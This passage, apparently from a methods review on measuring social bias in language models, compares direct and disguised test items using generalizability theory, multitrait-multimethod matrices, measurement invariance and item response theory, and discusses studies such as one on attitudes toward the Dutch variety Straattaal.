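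None of these tasks involves asking the model openly whether it agrees with a stereotype, so the reversals are between disguised formats. Gan and colleagues came closer to comparing direct and disguised items in a small follow-up. They picked five statements on which three models had answered differently when asked directly and when choosing between two people. The models rejected the statement all 15 times they were asked directly, but chose the stereotyped person in 14 of 15 choices. When then asked for their own view, they rejected the stereotype every time. This shows that choosing a person is not the same as endorsing a claim, but it doesn't show how common the difference is, because the statements were hand-picked.

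Faulty conversions could also produce reversals. Two people checked 200 of the 800 conversions, and 17 had critical faults. Eight of the 200 gave away the answer, and seven no longer matched the original statement. Critical faults were easy to miss. One reviewer flagged 6 items and the other flagged 17, but they agreed on only five. Removing the faulty items left all nine reversals in place and added a tenth, which involved a near tie. The other 600 conversions have not been checked.

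### Choices that contradict their explanations

In the four-task experiment, each response had to contain a choice and a short explanation. Three language models judged whether the explanation endorsed the stereotype. In 34.2% of 7,959 usable responses, only one of the two was biased. It was the choice in 31.2% of all usable responses and the explanation in 3.0%.

In one response, GPT-OSS 20B had to use either "man" or "woman" to complete a sentence about who is better suited to careers in science and technology. It chose "man" and then described the sentence as an inaccurate stereotype. Because it had to pick one of the two words, it could reject the claim only in its explanation.

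The 34.2% is approximate because the judging was imperfect. The judges agreed with human coders on 92.7% of explanations in an ordinary sample but only 75.9% in a sample chosen to be difficult. Counting only explanations that all three judges agreed on lowers the figure to about 31%. Asking for an explanation may also affect the choice. In matched cases, choices made in this format agreed with those made in the tasks' original format only 61.2% of the time.

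### One template or many

A researcher limited to 200 responses per model could put all 200 statements through one template or spread the responses over many templates. Gan and colleagues simulated 10,000 audits of each kind by drawing from responses they had already collected. They compared the results with each model's average over the 360 templates that ask for a definite choice.

| Audit with 200 responses per model | Average error in points | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
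|---|---|---|
| One template | 10.63 | 20.6% |
| Random mix of statements and templates | 1.86 | 4.8% |
| Equal weight for 18 variations | 1.75 | 5.5% |

The models' averages over the 360 templates range from 3.6% to 26.2%, so an error of 10.63 points is nearly half the distance between the least and most biased model. Spreading the same number of responses over more templates removes most of this error, and a random spread works about as well as a planned one. The comparison favours broad audits, because they sample from the same mix of templates that defines the right answer. Someone interested only in direct agreement would need a different standard.

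That choice of standard greatly changes how these eight models rank. GPT-OSS 20B is the least biased on the five direct wordings and the most biased on the broad mix. The rank correlation between the two orders is −0.02, or 0.46 without GPT-OSS 20B. Several wordings of one question can therefore agree well with each other but poorly predict how models respond to other kinds of question.

### Rankings that shift with the prompt

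Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2025) found much less stable rankings in *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations*. They gave BBQ questions to 26 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, using ten prompts. The prompts differed only in their instructions and in whether the answer options had upper-case or lower-case letters. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders.

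For gender questions with too little information to answer, τ between the bias rankings ranged from 0.43 to 0.77, depending on the pair of prompts. At a τ of 0.43, about 28% of pairs changed order. When the questions contained enough information, τ ranged from −0.09 to 0.71. Adding four worked examples to each prompt raised the two lowest values to 0.53 and 0.51.

A τ of 0.45 between one direct prompt and one disguised prompt would not be enough to show that the formats measure partly different things. Some of Hida and colleagues' prompts agreed no better than that, although they asked the same questions in the same format. These are the lowest values among 45 pairs of prompts, and the models are small and now old. The newer models in BiAxisBias kept a steadier order across wordings. A study therefore has to measure the noise from wording on its own models rather than rely on earlier research.

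Bias scores can become steadier without the model becoming less biased. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested 54 variants of each prompt on some of their models and benchmarks. Telling models to reason step by step made the scores vary less between variants, but it also made the models more biased when they had to choose between two groups.

### Splitting up the variation

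Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out in 1972, measures these sources of noise together. BiAxisBias borrows its central idea, that one prompt is a sample from many acceptable ones. The theory treats each answer as a sum of parts:

answer = overall average + model + statement + wording + format + combinations of these + remaining noise

The model part is how biased a model is across all the questions. The statement part is how much more biased every model's answers are for a given stereotype, and the wording and format parts work the same way. If every model answers the same items, these shared parts raise or lower all the scores together, so they cannot change the models' ranking. Only parts that involve the model can change it, such as one model's tendency to give more biased answers to a particular wording.

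Within one format, the error variance of a model's average score is

error = V(model × statement)/s + V(model × wording)/w + V(model × statement × wording)/(s × w) + V(repeat)/(s × w × r)

Here V is the variance of each part, and s, w and r are the numbers of statements, wordings and repeats. More repeats shrink only the last term. The reliability is B/(B + error), where B is the variance between models' noise-free scores in the format.

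The formats themselves differ to the extent that models react differently to them, which is V(model × format). If noise-free scores vary equally in both formats, their correlation is

V(model)/(V(model) + V(model × format))

For instance, when V(model × format) equals V(model), the correlation is 0.5. With only one wording per format, V(model × format) can't be separated from V(model × wording), so noise from wording looks like a difference between formats.

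In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) works through a simulated example in which language models grade students' written requests. Repeated grades from one model and prompt agreed almost perfectly, at 0.91 to 0.94, but the reliability of a single grade was 0.74 once the model and prompt could vary. Five repeats raised it to 0.78, while four calls spread over two models and two prompts raised it to 0.88. Because the models are graders rather than respondents, the example is also relevant to studies that use models to score free text.

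Wording does not always matter much. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, analysed a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. About 80% of the error variance came from the choice of questions and only 2.7% from the wording of the prompt. Messing left out a fifth wording that did not ask for a letter as the answer, which caused many responses to be cut off. Including it and counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share due to wording to 70%. Estimates of wording noise therefore depend on which rewordings researchers accept as equivalent, and they should decide this before they see the scores.

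### A design for 30,000 calls

Suppose a study of direct and disguised items is limited to 30,000 calls. It could test 20 models, from as many developers as possible, on 100 matched statements in both formats. With six wordings per format and one call for each wording, that takes 20 × 100 × 2 × 6 = 24,000 calls. The other 6,000 could be used to repeat the calls for 25 of the statements, in every wording and format, to measure how much a model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same.

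The main part of the design uses 600 calls per model in each format. The next table compares other ways to use those calls. It assumes variances, in squared percentage points, of 50 between models, 500 for model × statement, 16 for model × wording, and 200 each for the combination of all three and for repeats. The values of 50 and 16 roughly match BiAxisBias, and the others are guesses.

| Statements | Wordings | Repeats | Error variance | Reliability |
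|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 3 | 19.8 | 0.72 |
| 200 | 3 | 1 | 8.5 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 6 | 1 | 8.3 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 6 | 5 | 29.7 | 0.63 |

For the design with 100 statements, the error is 500/100 + 16/6 + 200/600 + 200/600, or about 8.3. Using 200 statements and three wordings is almost as reliable but requires writing and checking twice as many matched pairs. Three wordings also give a poor estimate of how much wording matters, and Kishore advises six to ten. A small pilot study, which Messing recommends, would replace the guessed variances with estimates from data.

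The number of models limits the study more than the number of calls does. With 20 independent models, a correlation of 0.5 between formats has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.77. Testing 40 models on 50 statements each would take the same number of calls and narrow the interval to between 0.22 and 0.70, while reliability would fall only to 0.78. This is worth doing if 40 reasonably independent models exist. Adding more sizes of the same few models would help much less.

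With six wordings, researchers can also compare the effect of disguising the questions with the effect of rewording them. They can divide the direct wordings into two sets of three and correlate the models' scores on the two sets. They can then correlate each set with three of the disguised wordings, using the same statements throughout. If the two direct sets correlate at 0.90 and the direct and disguised sets at 0.85, disguising the questions changes the models' ranking little more than rewording does. If the direct and disguised sets correlate at only 0.30, rewording alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

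## Testing whether scores from the two formats agree

Direct and disguised scores can correlate well above the level of noise without measuring the same bias, so their correlation is hard to interpret until researchers compare it with others. Suppose direct and disguised tests of gender bias correlate moderately, at 0.40, across a set of models, while direct tests of gender bias and direct tests of age bias correlate at 0.60. In that case, a model's gender score depends more on how researchers asked than on which bias they asked about.

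### Two biases in two formats

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes a way to make this comparison. Researchers measure at least two traits, each with at least two methods, and put the correlations between all the scores in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. For bias tests, the traits are biases and the methods are question formats. Testing two biases in two formats gives each model four scores, which form six pairs to correlate. The numbers below are invented, and the diagonal shows each score's reliability.

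| | Gender, direct | Age, direct | Gender, disguised | Age, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, direct | (0.60) | | | |
| Age, direct | 0.30 | (0.60) | | |
| Gender, disguised | 0.40 | 0.15 | (0.50) | |
| Age, disguised | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.20 | (0.50) |

The two formats' scores for the same bias correlate at 0.40 for gender and 0.38 for age. To support convergent validity, these correlations need to be clearly above zero and higher than the correlations between scores that share neither bias nor format, which are 0.15 and 0.12 here. If the correlations between unrelated scores were just as high, some general property of the models would be raising or lowering all four scores together.

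The hardest test is to compare same-bias correlations across formats with correlations between different biases in the same format, which are 0.30 for direct items and 0.20 for disguised ones. In this example the same-bias correlations are higher, so the scores depend more on the bias being measured than on the format. If the two direct scores correlated at 0.50 and the two gender scores at only 0.15, format would matter more.

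Two direct scores may correlate highly because of yes-saying, because of training against every kind of open prejudice, or because models with a strong gender bias also have a strong age bias. In the last case, the 0.30 is not purely a method effect. Adding a neutral topic in both formats, such as preferences between kinds of weather, helps to separate these explanations, because yes-saying should affect answers about weather too.

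The comparison also requires many models. With 20 independent models, a correlation of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.05 to 0.72, and a correlation of 0.30 has one of about −0.16 to 0.66, so 20 models are too few to show which is larger. Testing more biases helps somewhat, because averages of several correlations vary less than single values. Six biases in two formats give six correlations between formats for the same bias and 30 between different biases in the same format.

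### Correcting for noise

Noise lowers all the correlations in the matrix, and it lowers those of the least reliable scores most. If the errors in two scores are unrelated to each other and to the consistent parts, they add nothing to the covariance between the scores but do add to each score's variance. Only a fraction of each variance, equal to the reliability, belongs to the consistent part. The correlation between the consistent parts is therefore

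corrected correlation = observed correlation/√(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

In the example, the corrected correlation for gender is 0.40/√(0.6 × 0.5), or 0.73, and for age it is 0.69. The same-format correlations rise to 0.50 and 0.40, and the correlations between scores that share neither bias nor format rise to 0.27 and 0.22.

In this case the correction leaves the order of the correlations unchanged, but it can reverse the order when one format is much noisier than the other. Suppose direct scores have a reliability of 0.90 and disguised scores 0.40. The correction then raises an observed correlation of 0.45 between two direct scores to 0.50, and one of 0.40 between a direct and a disguised score to 0.67.

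The correction depends on accurate estimates of reliability. If researchers estimate reliability by repeating a single wording, they miss the noise from rewording, so their estimate is too high and they correct too little. Yes-saying can also inflate the estimate, as it did in Meyer and colleagues' personality scales. If the estimates are too low, the correction is too large. With reliabilities of 0.3 and 0.4 instead of 0.5 and 0.6, the corrected correlation for gender would be 1.15, above the maximum possible value of 1.

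The errors in the two formats must also be unrelated. If the same model grades free text in both formats and misreads certain respondents in the same way, its mistakes raise the observed correlation, and the correction magnifies that increase. The correction also doesn't remove method effects, because a format that consistently raises some models' scores adds to reliability.

Finally, the correction widens the interval as well as raising the estimate. With 20 models, correcting a correlation of 0.40 to 0.73 gives an interval of −0.09 to 1.31, even if the reliabilities are known exactly. That interval includes both no correlation and a perfect one.

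### Existing benchmarks and the problem of uniform answers

Published benchmarks rarely cover the same biases in the same formats, so researchers can't fill in a matrix from them alone. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted the approach to benchmarks of abilities and safety. They ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models and compared the model rankings from the 48 benchmarks that passed their checks.

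The benchmarks of race and gender bias failed the hardest test, because a model's ranking on one benchmark's gender questions was closer to its ranking on the same benchmark's race questions than to its ranking on another benchmark's gender questions. In a separate analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing a score format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

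A benchmark labeled as a test of bias may also partly measure reasoning. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.23. Desai and colleagues point out that a model may fail to choose "not answerable" because it reasons poorly. A weak correlation between BBQ accuracy and a direct test might therefore reflect differences in reasoning and be little evidence of hidden prejudice. However, general ability may drive many of the rankings, and the analysis does not control for it.

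The study provides little evidence about how direct and disguised items compare. Desai and colleagues left out Bai and colleagues' two disguised tests for lack of a licence. They also dropped a DecodingTrust test of whether models agree with stereotypes, because the best and median models' scores differed by less than 5% of the scale. When nearly all models reject nearly every stereotype, their direct scores differ too little to correlate with scores on other tests.

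An early study of the gap has the same limitation. In *Mind vs. Mouth*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT and GPT-4 fill in the groups in sentences such as "A are secretaries as B are CEOs". They collected 100 answers that mentioned gender for each of ten pairs of occupations or activities, and between 83 and 100 answers per pair were stereotyped. They then asked the models whether the stereotyped sentences were right or wrong. The models accepted none of them except ten of GPT-4's about sewing and carpentry.

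The researchers interpreted this as a sign that the models have separate implicit and explicit levels. But the study covered two models, and their direct scores were almost always zero, so it could show a difference between the average scores but not whether the two measures agree.

### Attitudes to a Dutch street variety

Testing for agreement requires a topic on which direct answers vary. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) studied one such topic in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*. Straattaal, or "street language", developed in Dutch cities with large migrant communities and mixes Dutch with words from languages such as Sranan, spoken in Suriname. The study's main question was how strongly people and language models associate Straattaal with people who have a migration background.

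The researchers first tested 83 people with an IAT that used six Straattaal words, their standard Dutch equivalents, and names typical of people with and without a migration background. The same people rated Straattaal and standard Dutch on separate 100-point scales running from one background to the other, and the difference between the ratings was the direct score. Both measures showed a strong association between language variety and background, averaging 0.99 on the IAT, which runs from −2 to 2, and 45 points on the direct score. But the two scores correlated at only 0.19.

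Seven language models then did nearly the same rating task and a version of Bai and colleagues' word association test. In the association test, a model assigned one of two names to each of 75 Straattaal words and their standard equivalents. Half of the prompts named the two language varieties and the two groups, and half did not. In both tasks, models answered from no particular perspective, as someone who uses Straattaal, or as someone who doesn't.

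The two measures correlated at 0.58 when the word test did not show the labels. For the version with labels, the paper gives 0.67 in its results and 0.73 in its later comparison with people, without explaining the difference. The ratings always showed the labels, so either figure would fit the idea that tests agree better when their tasks are more alike. But with so few models, the increase from 0.58 could easily be due to chance.

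### Why pooling prompts with models matters

Oldenhof and colleagues pooled models and perspectives to calculate these correlations. Their p-values are consistent with a sample of 21 points, three for each model. Treating these points as independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If there were no relation, a correlation of 0.58 or more would occur about one time in 250 with 21 independent points, but one time in ten with seven, one per model.

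Pooling also mixes two questions: whether models that score high on one test also score high on the other, and whether an instruction moves both scores in the same direction. The invented example below shows how different the answers can be. Each cell gives the direct score, then the disguised score.

| Perspective | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| User of the variety | 10, 30 | 20, 20 | 30, 10 |
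| None | 40, 60 | 50, 50 | 60, 40 |
| Non-user | 70, 90 | 80, 80 | 90, 70 |

Within every row, the models rank in opposite orders on the two tests, so the correlation is −1. Across all nine cells, the correlation is 0.80 because the instruction raises or lowers both scores together. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) similarly warns that correlations between measures can shift with the models, prompt framing, format and temperature.

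The instruction had a weaker effect in the real study. Answering as a user of Straattaal lowered the ethnicity ratings by about 12 points, while the models' average ratings ranged from −17.5 to 50.4. Pooling is therefore unlikely to have created the whole correlation. Averaging over the prompts gives one pair of scores per model:

| Model | Word association | Ethnicity rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.87 | 50.4 |
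| GPT-5.1 | 0.80 | 49.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 34.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.55 | 44.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.48 | −2.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.41 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.05 | −17.5 |

The models rank in a similar order on both measures. The rank correlation is 0.82, which would occur by chance only about one time in 60, but its 95% confidence interval extends down to about 0.2. The interval would be wider if it accounted for two of the models coming from OpenAI and two from Google. The correlation falls to 0.71 without Qwen3 30B.

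The other ratings provide a rough check of discriminant validity. The same models rated how strongly they associated Straattaal with low social class, men, young people and the urban west of the Netherlands, and how negatively they viewed it. Word association scores correlate at 0.68 with both the class and the gender ratings, 0.36 with age, −0.04 with the overall evaluation and −0.43 with region. The correlation with the ethnicity ratings is the highest, as it should be, at 0.82, but seven models are too few to distinguish that from 0.68.

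Familiarity with Straattaal could also produce the agreement. A model that knows the variety well should associate it more strongly with its usual speakers than a model that doesn't, whether the question is direct or disguised. When Oldenhof and colleagues counted only the words that each model could paraphrase correctly, the word association scores fell by 0.08 and the overall pattern remained. So unknown words did not create the association, but models may still differ in how much they have learned about who uses the words.

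The correlations of 0.58 for models and 0.19 for people are not enough to conclude that models have a single attitude where people have two. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest as one possibility that people process the two tasks differently and models do not, but the gap could also come from chance or measurement noise. If the seven models are the respondents, the interval around 0.58 runs from about −0.3 to 0.9, which includes 0.19. Noise may also lower the human correlation more, because each person took the IAT once, while the models' scores average many responses. If the IAT's reliability is 0.50 and the ratings' is 0.80, correcting for noise raises the human correlation to 0.30.

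### People take the word test

The IAT is also a different task from the word test, so Oldenhof and colleagues gave a version of the word test to another 40 people. For each of the 12 words, participants chose between two names. They did this four times, with male and female names and with and without labels, and then completed the ratings.

The average score was 0.84 out of a possible 1. In 100 of the 160 completed tests, participants gave every Straattaal word to the name associated with a migration background and every standard word to the other. Showing the labels made no difference to the average. Oldenhof and colleagues infer that many participants recognised the two varieties and sorted the words by a rule instead of judging each one separately. The scores did not correlate significantly with the ratings, but so many scores were at or near the maximum that there was little variation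 to correlate.

The evidence for deliberate sorting is indirect because it comes from the pattern of answers, not from reaction times or participants' own explanations. Repeating the test with the same words may also have made the rule easier to spot. Still, an untimed task lets people work out an answer, and a task they can solve on purpose doesn't isolate an automatic process. Oldenhof and colleagues therefore consider the word test an indirect measure of explicit attitudes, at least in people.

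The result removes one reason for calling the models' score "implicit". The word test resembles the IAT in content but lacks the time pressure that justifies reading the IAT as a measure of automatic associations. The models' answers were also less uniform than people's, which may mean that the models treated words more individually, but this isn't evidence of an automatic process either.

### When signals of the same group disagree

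Tonneau and colleagues found much less agreement in their study of advice to users, which also appeared as *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity*. They followed Campbell and Fiske, treating the user's race or gender as the trait and the way of signalling it as the method. Their results for race fail Campbell and Fiske's hardest test, because the correlation was 0.66 between different signals of the same race but 0.98 between different races with the same type of signal.

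These correlations are calculated across requests for advice rather than across models, so they measure whether two signals change the same answers, not whether they rank models in the same order. Every change is measured against the same answers without a signal, so random variation in those answers pushes the correlations up. Noise pulls the correlations for dialect down, because each request had only one dialect version, whereas the results for names were averaged over 100 names per race from each source.

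The direction of the differences between groups is stronger evidence. The study covered three models and three kinds of advice. In eight of the nine combinations, at least two signals showed racial differences in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The same was true of gender. A researcher who used only one signal would have found the opposite direction from most signals in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender.

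This may be partly because some signals barely conveyed race. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to infer the user's race, it identified Black users 99.3% of the time from a label, but only 9.7% of the time from dialect and less than 2% from earlier conversations. From names, it identified them 8.6% to 35.6% of the time, depending on the source of the names. A model's stated guess may not match how it processes the prompt, but these differences are large.

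The signals also change the text in other ways. For example, dialect makes a request easier to read, while earlier conversations make the prompt harder to read. Reading difficulty predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and type of advice. OLMo 2 7B never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet its advice differed more between dialect and standard English than that of the other two models. The wording itself may have changed the advice, without any inference about race.

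### What explains the mixed results

Scores from names agreed much better with scores from labels than with scores from dialect. A separate implicit attitude does not explain these results well. Names and dialect both signal race without stating it, so if disguise mattered most, their scores should agree with each other better than with scores from labels.

Shared content better explains when the scores agree. Oldenhof and colleagues' two tasks concern the same link between one variety and one group, whereas a name, a dialect and a past conversation each convey different things besides race. Wen and colleagues found that the correlation with dialogue scores rose from 0.18 to 0.61 when the direct items included the same situation, which also suggests that shared content matters, although seven models are too few to be sure.

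The agreement in that study may not extend to statements such as "women are bad at managing people". Ratings of Straattaal differed greatly between models, while direct scores for familiar stereotypes are often close to zero and so vary less. Associating Straattaal with migrants is also partly accurate, given where it came from, so developers have less reason to train models to deny it.

Noise can explain some of the low correlations, but it can hardly explain scores that point in opposite directions with confidence intervals that don't overlap. The age of the models also explains little, since Oldenhof and colleagues and Tonneau and colleagues both tested recent GPT-5 models, and Desai and colleagues found similar patterns in models released before and after October 2024.

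None of these studies tests several biases with matched direct and disguised items on a large set of models. The 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues has the right layout for a multitrait-multimethod matrix, with six topics in both formats, but its six chat models are too few to show whether the bias or the format matters more.

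## Testing whether items work the same way in both formats

Total scores can correlate perfectly across formats while individual items work differently. Suppose three models answer two items in each format, with these invented percentages of biased answers:

| Model | Direct, item 1 | Direct, item 2 | Direct average | Disguised, item 1 | Disguised, item 2 | Disguised average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
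| A | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| B | 20% | 20% | 20% | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| C | 30% | 30% | 30% | 90% | 20% | 55% |

The two averages rise together, so they correlate at 1. But on the disguised version of item 2, the model that is most biased on everything else gives the fewest biased answers. The average hides this only because scores on item 1 rise so steeply. With four items like item 2 for every one like item 1, the disguised test would rank the models in the opposite order. Researchers therefore have to test each item, because differences between items can cancel out in a total score without making the individual items acceptable, as Wallin and Huang (2026) warn in *Differential Item Functioning*.

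### Same structure, same loadings, same intercepts

The usual starting point is a factor model, which describes each answer as

x = τ + λθ + ε

Here x is a language model's answer to an item, such as its average rating over several runs, and θ is its level of the latent trait. The loading λ is how much the expected answer changes when the trait rises by one unit. The intercept τ is the expected answer when the trait is zero, and ε is everything else that affects the answer. Each item starts with its own loading and intercept in each format. Researchers then require more and more of these numbers to be equal:

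1. Same structure (configural invariance). The same items go together in both formats. If gender and age items form two groups when asked directly but a single group when disguised, the formats have no matching traits to compare.
2. Same loadings (metric invariance). A one-unit difference in the trait changes the answer to an item by the same amount in both formats. Researchers can then compare how widely models differ in each format, but not the averages.
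3. Same intercepts (scalar invariance). At the same level of the trait, an item gets the same expected answer in both formats. Researchers can then compare averages as well, because any overall gap amounts to one shift along the trait.

Sühr and colleagues mention an even stricter version, which also requires ε to have the same variance in both formats.

For example, suppose three items have loadings of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5 in both formats. If disguise raises their average answers by 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5 points, a one-unit increase in the trait explains all three changes, and each item's intercept can be the same in both formats. If the third item's average rises by 1.2 points instead, the increase in the trait explains only 0.5 of that, so the item's intercept must be 0.7 higher when disguised. Researchers can let that intercept differ between formats and keep the others equal, which psychologists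 call partial invariance.

Items work the same way in both formats if each item has the same loading and intercept in both. The averages are then equal only if the shift along the trait is also zero.

Psychologists mostly run this test on separate groups of people, such as speakers of two languages. When the same language models answer both formats, the test is more like comparing one group on two occasions. The two versions of an item can then share part of ε, since a model may respond in its own way to the claim about older people and smartphones in both formats. An analysis that ignores this overlap will make the traits the two formats measure look more alike than they are.

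*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) points out that if a personality test is not invariant between people and language models, either the test is flawed or personality works differently in the two. Similarly, a lack of invariance between direct and disguised formats could mean that an item was converted badly, or that the disguised items measure something different from the direct ones.

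### How good a fit is good enough

At each step, researchers check how well the equation reproduces the observed pattern of answers. Two common indices, the CFI and the TLI, compare its fit with that of a model in which the items are unrelated. A third, the RMSEA, measures the remaining misfit, adjusted for the model's complexity. Sühr and colleagues use the standard cut-offs of at least 0.95 for the CFI and TLI and at most 0.06 for the RMSEA. When researchers then require equal loadings or intercepts, they commonly use Cheung and Rensvold's rule that the CFI should fall by no more than 0.01.

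In a 2023 study by Sühr and colleagues, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 each answered a 60-item personality questionnaire as 100 different personas. A single factor model of all five traits fit GPT-4's answers best, but even there the CFI was only 0.58. Testing for equal loadings makes sense only if the structure fits each group separately, so the researchers could not run that step or the ones after it. They concluded that the questionnaire was not invariant between people and these models because its structure did not fit the models' answers.

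Their results for people show that a statistical model can miss the cut-offs because it leaves out something ordinary, such as facets or yes-saying. A miss therefore doesn't prove that the respondents are unusual. A five-trait model of people's answers to a similar questionnaire had a CFI of 0.71, also far below 0.95. For the 60-item questionnaire, people's answers came close to an acceptable fit when the model divided each trait into three facets, and adding a factor for yes-saying improved the fit further. The researchers could not estimate the version with that extra factor from the language models' answers.

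Answers to a scale can be highly reliable even when a single trait doesn't explain them well. With its earlier answers in context, Llama 2 had an average internal consistency of 0.94, but a factor model with one trait per scale fit its answers poorly (CFI = 0.49).

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had a similar problem in *Plausible but Not Valid*. They gave 37 language models the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees and had them answer 68 questions about work as those people. They planned to check invariance using the change in CFI, but left this check out of their scoring because the factor models did not converge reliably on the shorter scales.

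Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared the structure of the models' answers with that of 263 real employees, using a measure of how similar two sets of loadings are. It equals 1 when the loadings are proportional. On a questionnaire about engagement at work, the average similarity was 0.86, but it was still 0.76 after they shuffled the item labels, and ten of the 37 models did no better than chance. On a questionnaire about work performance, the average was 0.83. Shuffling reduced it to 0.37, and all 30 models with a usable solution did better than chance. A comparison of direct and disguised items needs a similar baseline, since loadings can look alike just because most items load strongly on one factor.

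The standard cut-offs also come from simulations with many more respondents than there are independent language models in most studies. In a small sample, a real difference in loadings may lower the fit too little to detect, so failing to find a difference is poor evidence that the formats are equivalent.

### A model for yes-or-no answers

The factor model assumes that answers rise with the trait in a straight line. This can't hold for the probability of agreeing with a stereotype, which can't fall below zero, and direct items are often close to that limit. Item response theory (IRT) avoids the problem by using the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of a biased answer. Log-odds of 0 correspond to 50%, and log-odds of −2 to about 12%. The two-parameter model is

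log-odds = a(θ − b)

An item's difficulty b is the trait level at which a biased answer has a 50% probability. A statement that only very prejudiced models would accept has a high difficulty. The discrimination a measures how sharply the item separates models with more of the trait from those with less.

Bachmann, van der Wal and colleagues (2024), in *fl-IRT-ing with Psychometrics to Improve NLP Bias Measurement*, argue that researchers should assess bias benchmarks this way. Researchers can use the item response model to find items that fail to separate more biased language models from less biased ones, and to check whether a benchmark detects subtle bias as well as severe bias. Bachmann and colleagues also prefer the item response model's estimates to a count of biased answers because the estimates use information about the items. For instance, suppose one language model agrees only with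 an item that has a discrimination of 2, and another agrees only with one that has a discrimination of 0.5. Both have one biased answer, but the two-parameter model gives the first a higher bias estimate.

This advantage depends on good estimates of discrimination, which are hard to get with few respondents. Weighting items by poor estimates may add more noise than information. In the simpler one-parameter, or Rasch, model, all items discriminate equally, so two language models with the same number of biased answers to the same items get the same estimate.

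### Uniform and non-uniform differences

To compare formats, researchers can add two terms to the equation:

log-odds = a(θ − b) + f(δ + γθ)

where f is 0 for the direct version of an item and 1 for the disguised one. The format shift δ makes a biased answer more or less likely for every model. The other term, γ, changes how well the item discriminates, from a in the direct version to a + γ in the disguised one. If either δ or γ differs from zero, the item shows differential item functioning (DIF), meaning that models with the same level of the trait respond to it differently in the two formats. The DIF is uniform if γ is zero, because the difference in log-odds is then the same for all models. Otherwise it is non-uniform.

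The table of agreement rates that illustrated Campbell's argument shows why this distinction matters. Suppose models A, B and C have trait levels of −1, 0 and 1, and all items have a discrimination of 1. Setting the difficulty to 2 for direct items and 0 for disguised ones reproduces the original percentages. The last column shows what happens if disguise also halves the discrimination.

| Model | Trait | Direct | Disguised, uniform shift | Disguised, half the discrimination |
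|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 5% | 27% | 38% |
| B | 0 | 12% | 50% | 50% |
| C | 1 | 27% | 73% | 62% |

A uniform shift of 2 in log-odds produces the original gaps of 22, 38 and 46 percentage points. With half the discrimination, the gaps are nearly equal, at 33, 38 and 35 points, even though disguise raises the log-odds by 2.5 for A, 2 for B and 1.5 for C. Comparing gaps in percentage points would therefore suggest a difference between the models in the first case and miss one in the second.

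In the earlier example where the order reversed, with disguised scores of 73%, 50% and 27%, γ is −2. The disguised items then have a discrimination of −1, so a model with more of the trait is less likely to give a biased answer to them.

Log-odds can also exaggerate the importance of a difference. A shift of 0.5 raises the probability of a biased answer from 50% to 62%, but only from 1% to 1.6% for a statement that a model almost always rejects. Wallin and Huang recommend also looking at differences in probability over the relevant range of trait levels.

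### One trait or two

So far, the equations have assumed a single trait behind both formats. The main alternative has two, with one trait θ₁ behind the direct items and another, θ₂, behind the disguised ones:

direct log-odds = a₁(θ₁ − b₁)

disguised log-odds = a₂(θ₂ − b₂)

The analysis estimates the correlation between θ₁ and θ₂ across language models. If it is 1, either trait can be predicted exactly from the other, so one trait is enough. If it is 0.5, many models with a high direct trait have a middling or low disguised trait. Unlike a correlation between total scores, this estimate already accounts for noise in the answers, but with few models it can be just as uncertain as a corrected correlation.

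An equation with two traits will nearly always fit the data at least slightly better than an equation with one, because it has more parameters to adjust. Researchers can check whether the improvement is real by fitting both equations to some of the answers and comparing how well they predict the rest. Leaving out all of a model's answers to some disguised items, while keeping its direct answers, makes this a demanding test.

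A two-trait model can fit better than a one-trait model even if language models have only one attitude. Suppose both formats measure the same prejudice, which accounts for 60% of the variance in each trait, and the other 40% comes from separate habits of responding to each format. The two traits would then correlate at 0.6. Two different attitudes that correlate at 0.6 would produce the same data. Measuring other biases, or a neutral topic, in both formats can help tell these cases apart, as in a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

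Differences in an ability that the analysis omits can also look like DIF. A disguised item in a long dialogue may depend partly on how well a model follows a conversation. If models that follow conversations better also tend to be less prejudiced, the disguised item will appear to separate more prejudiced models from less prejudiced ones differently than the direct item does, even if prejudice has the same effect in both formats. Wallin and Huang describe the general problem that respondents who match on one trait may still differ on another that the analysis leaves out.

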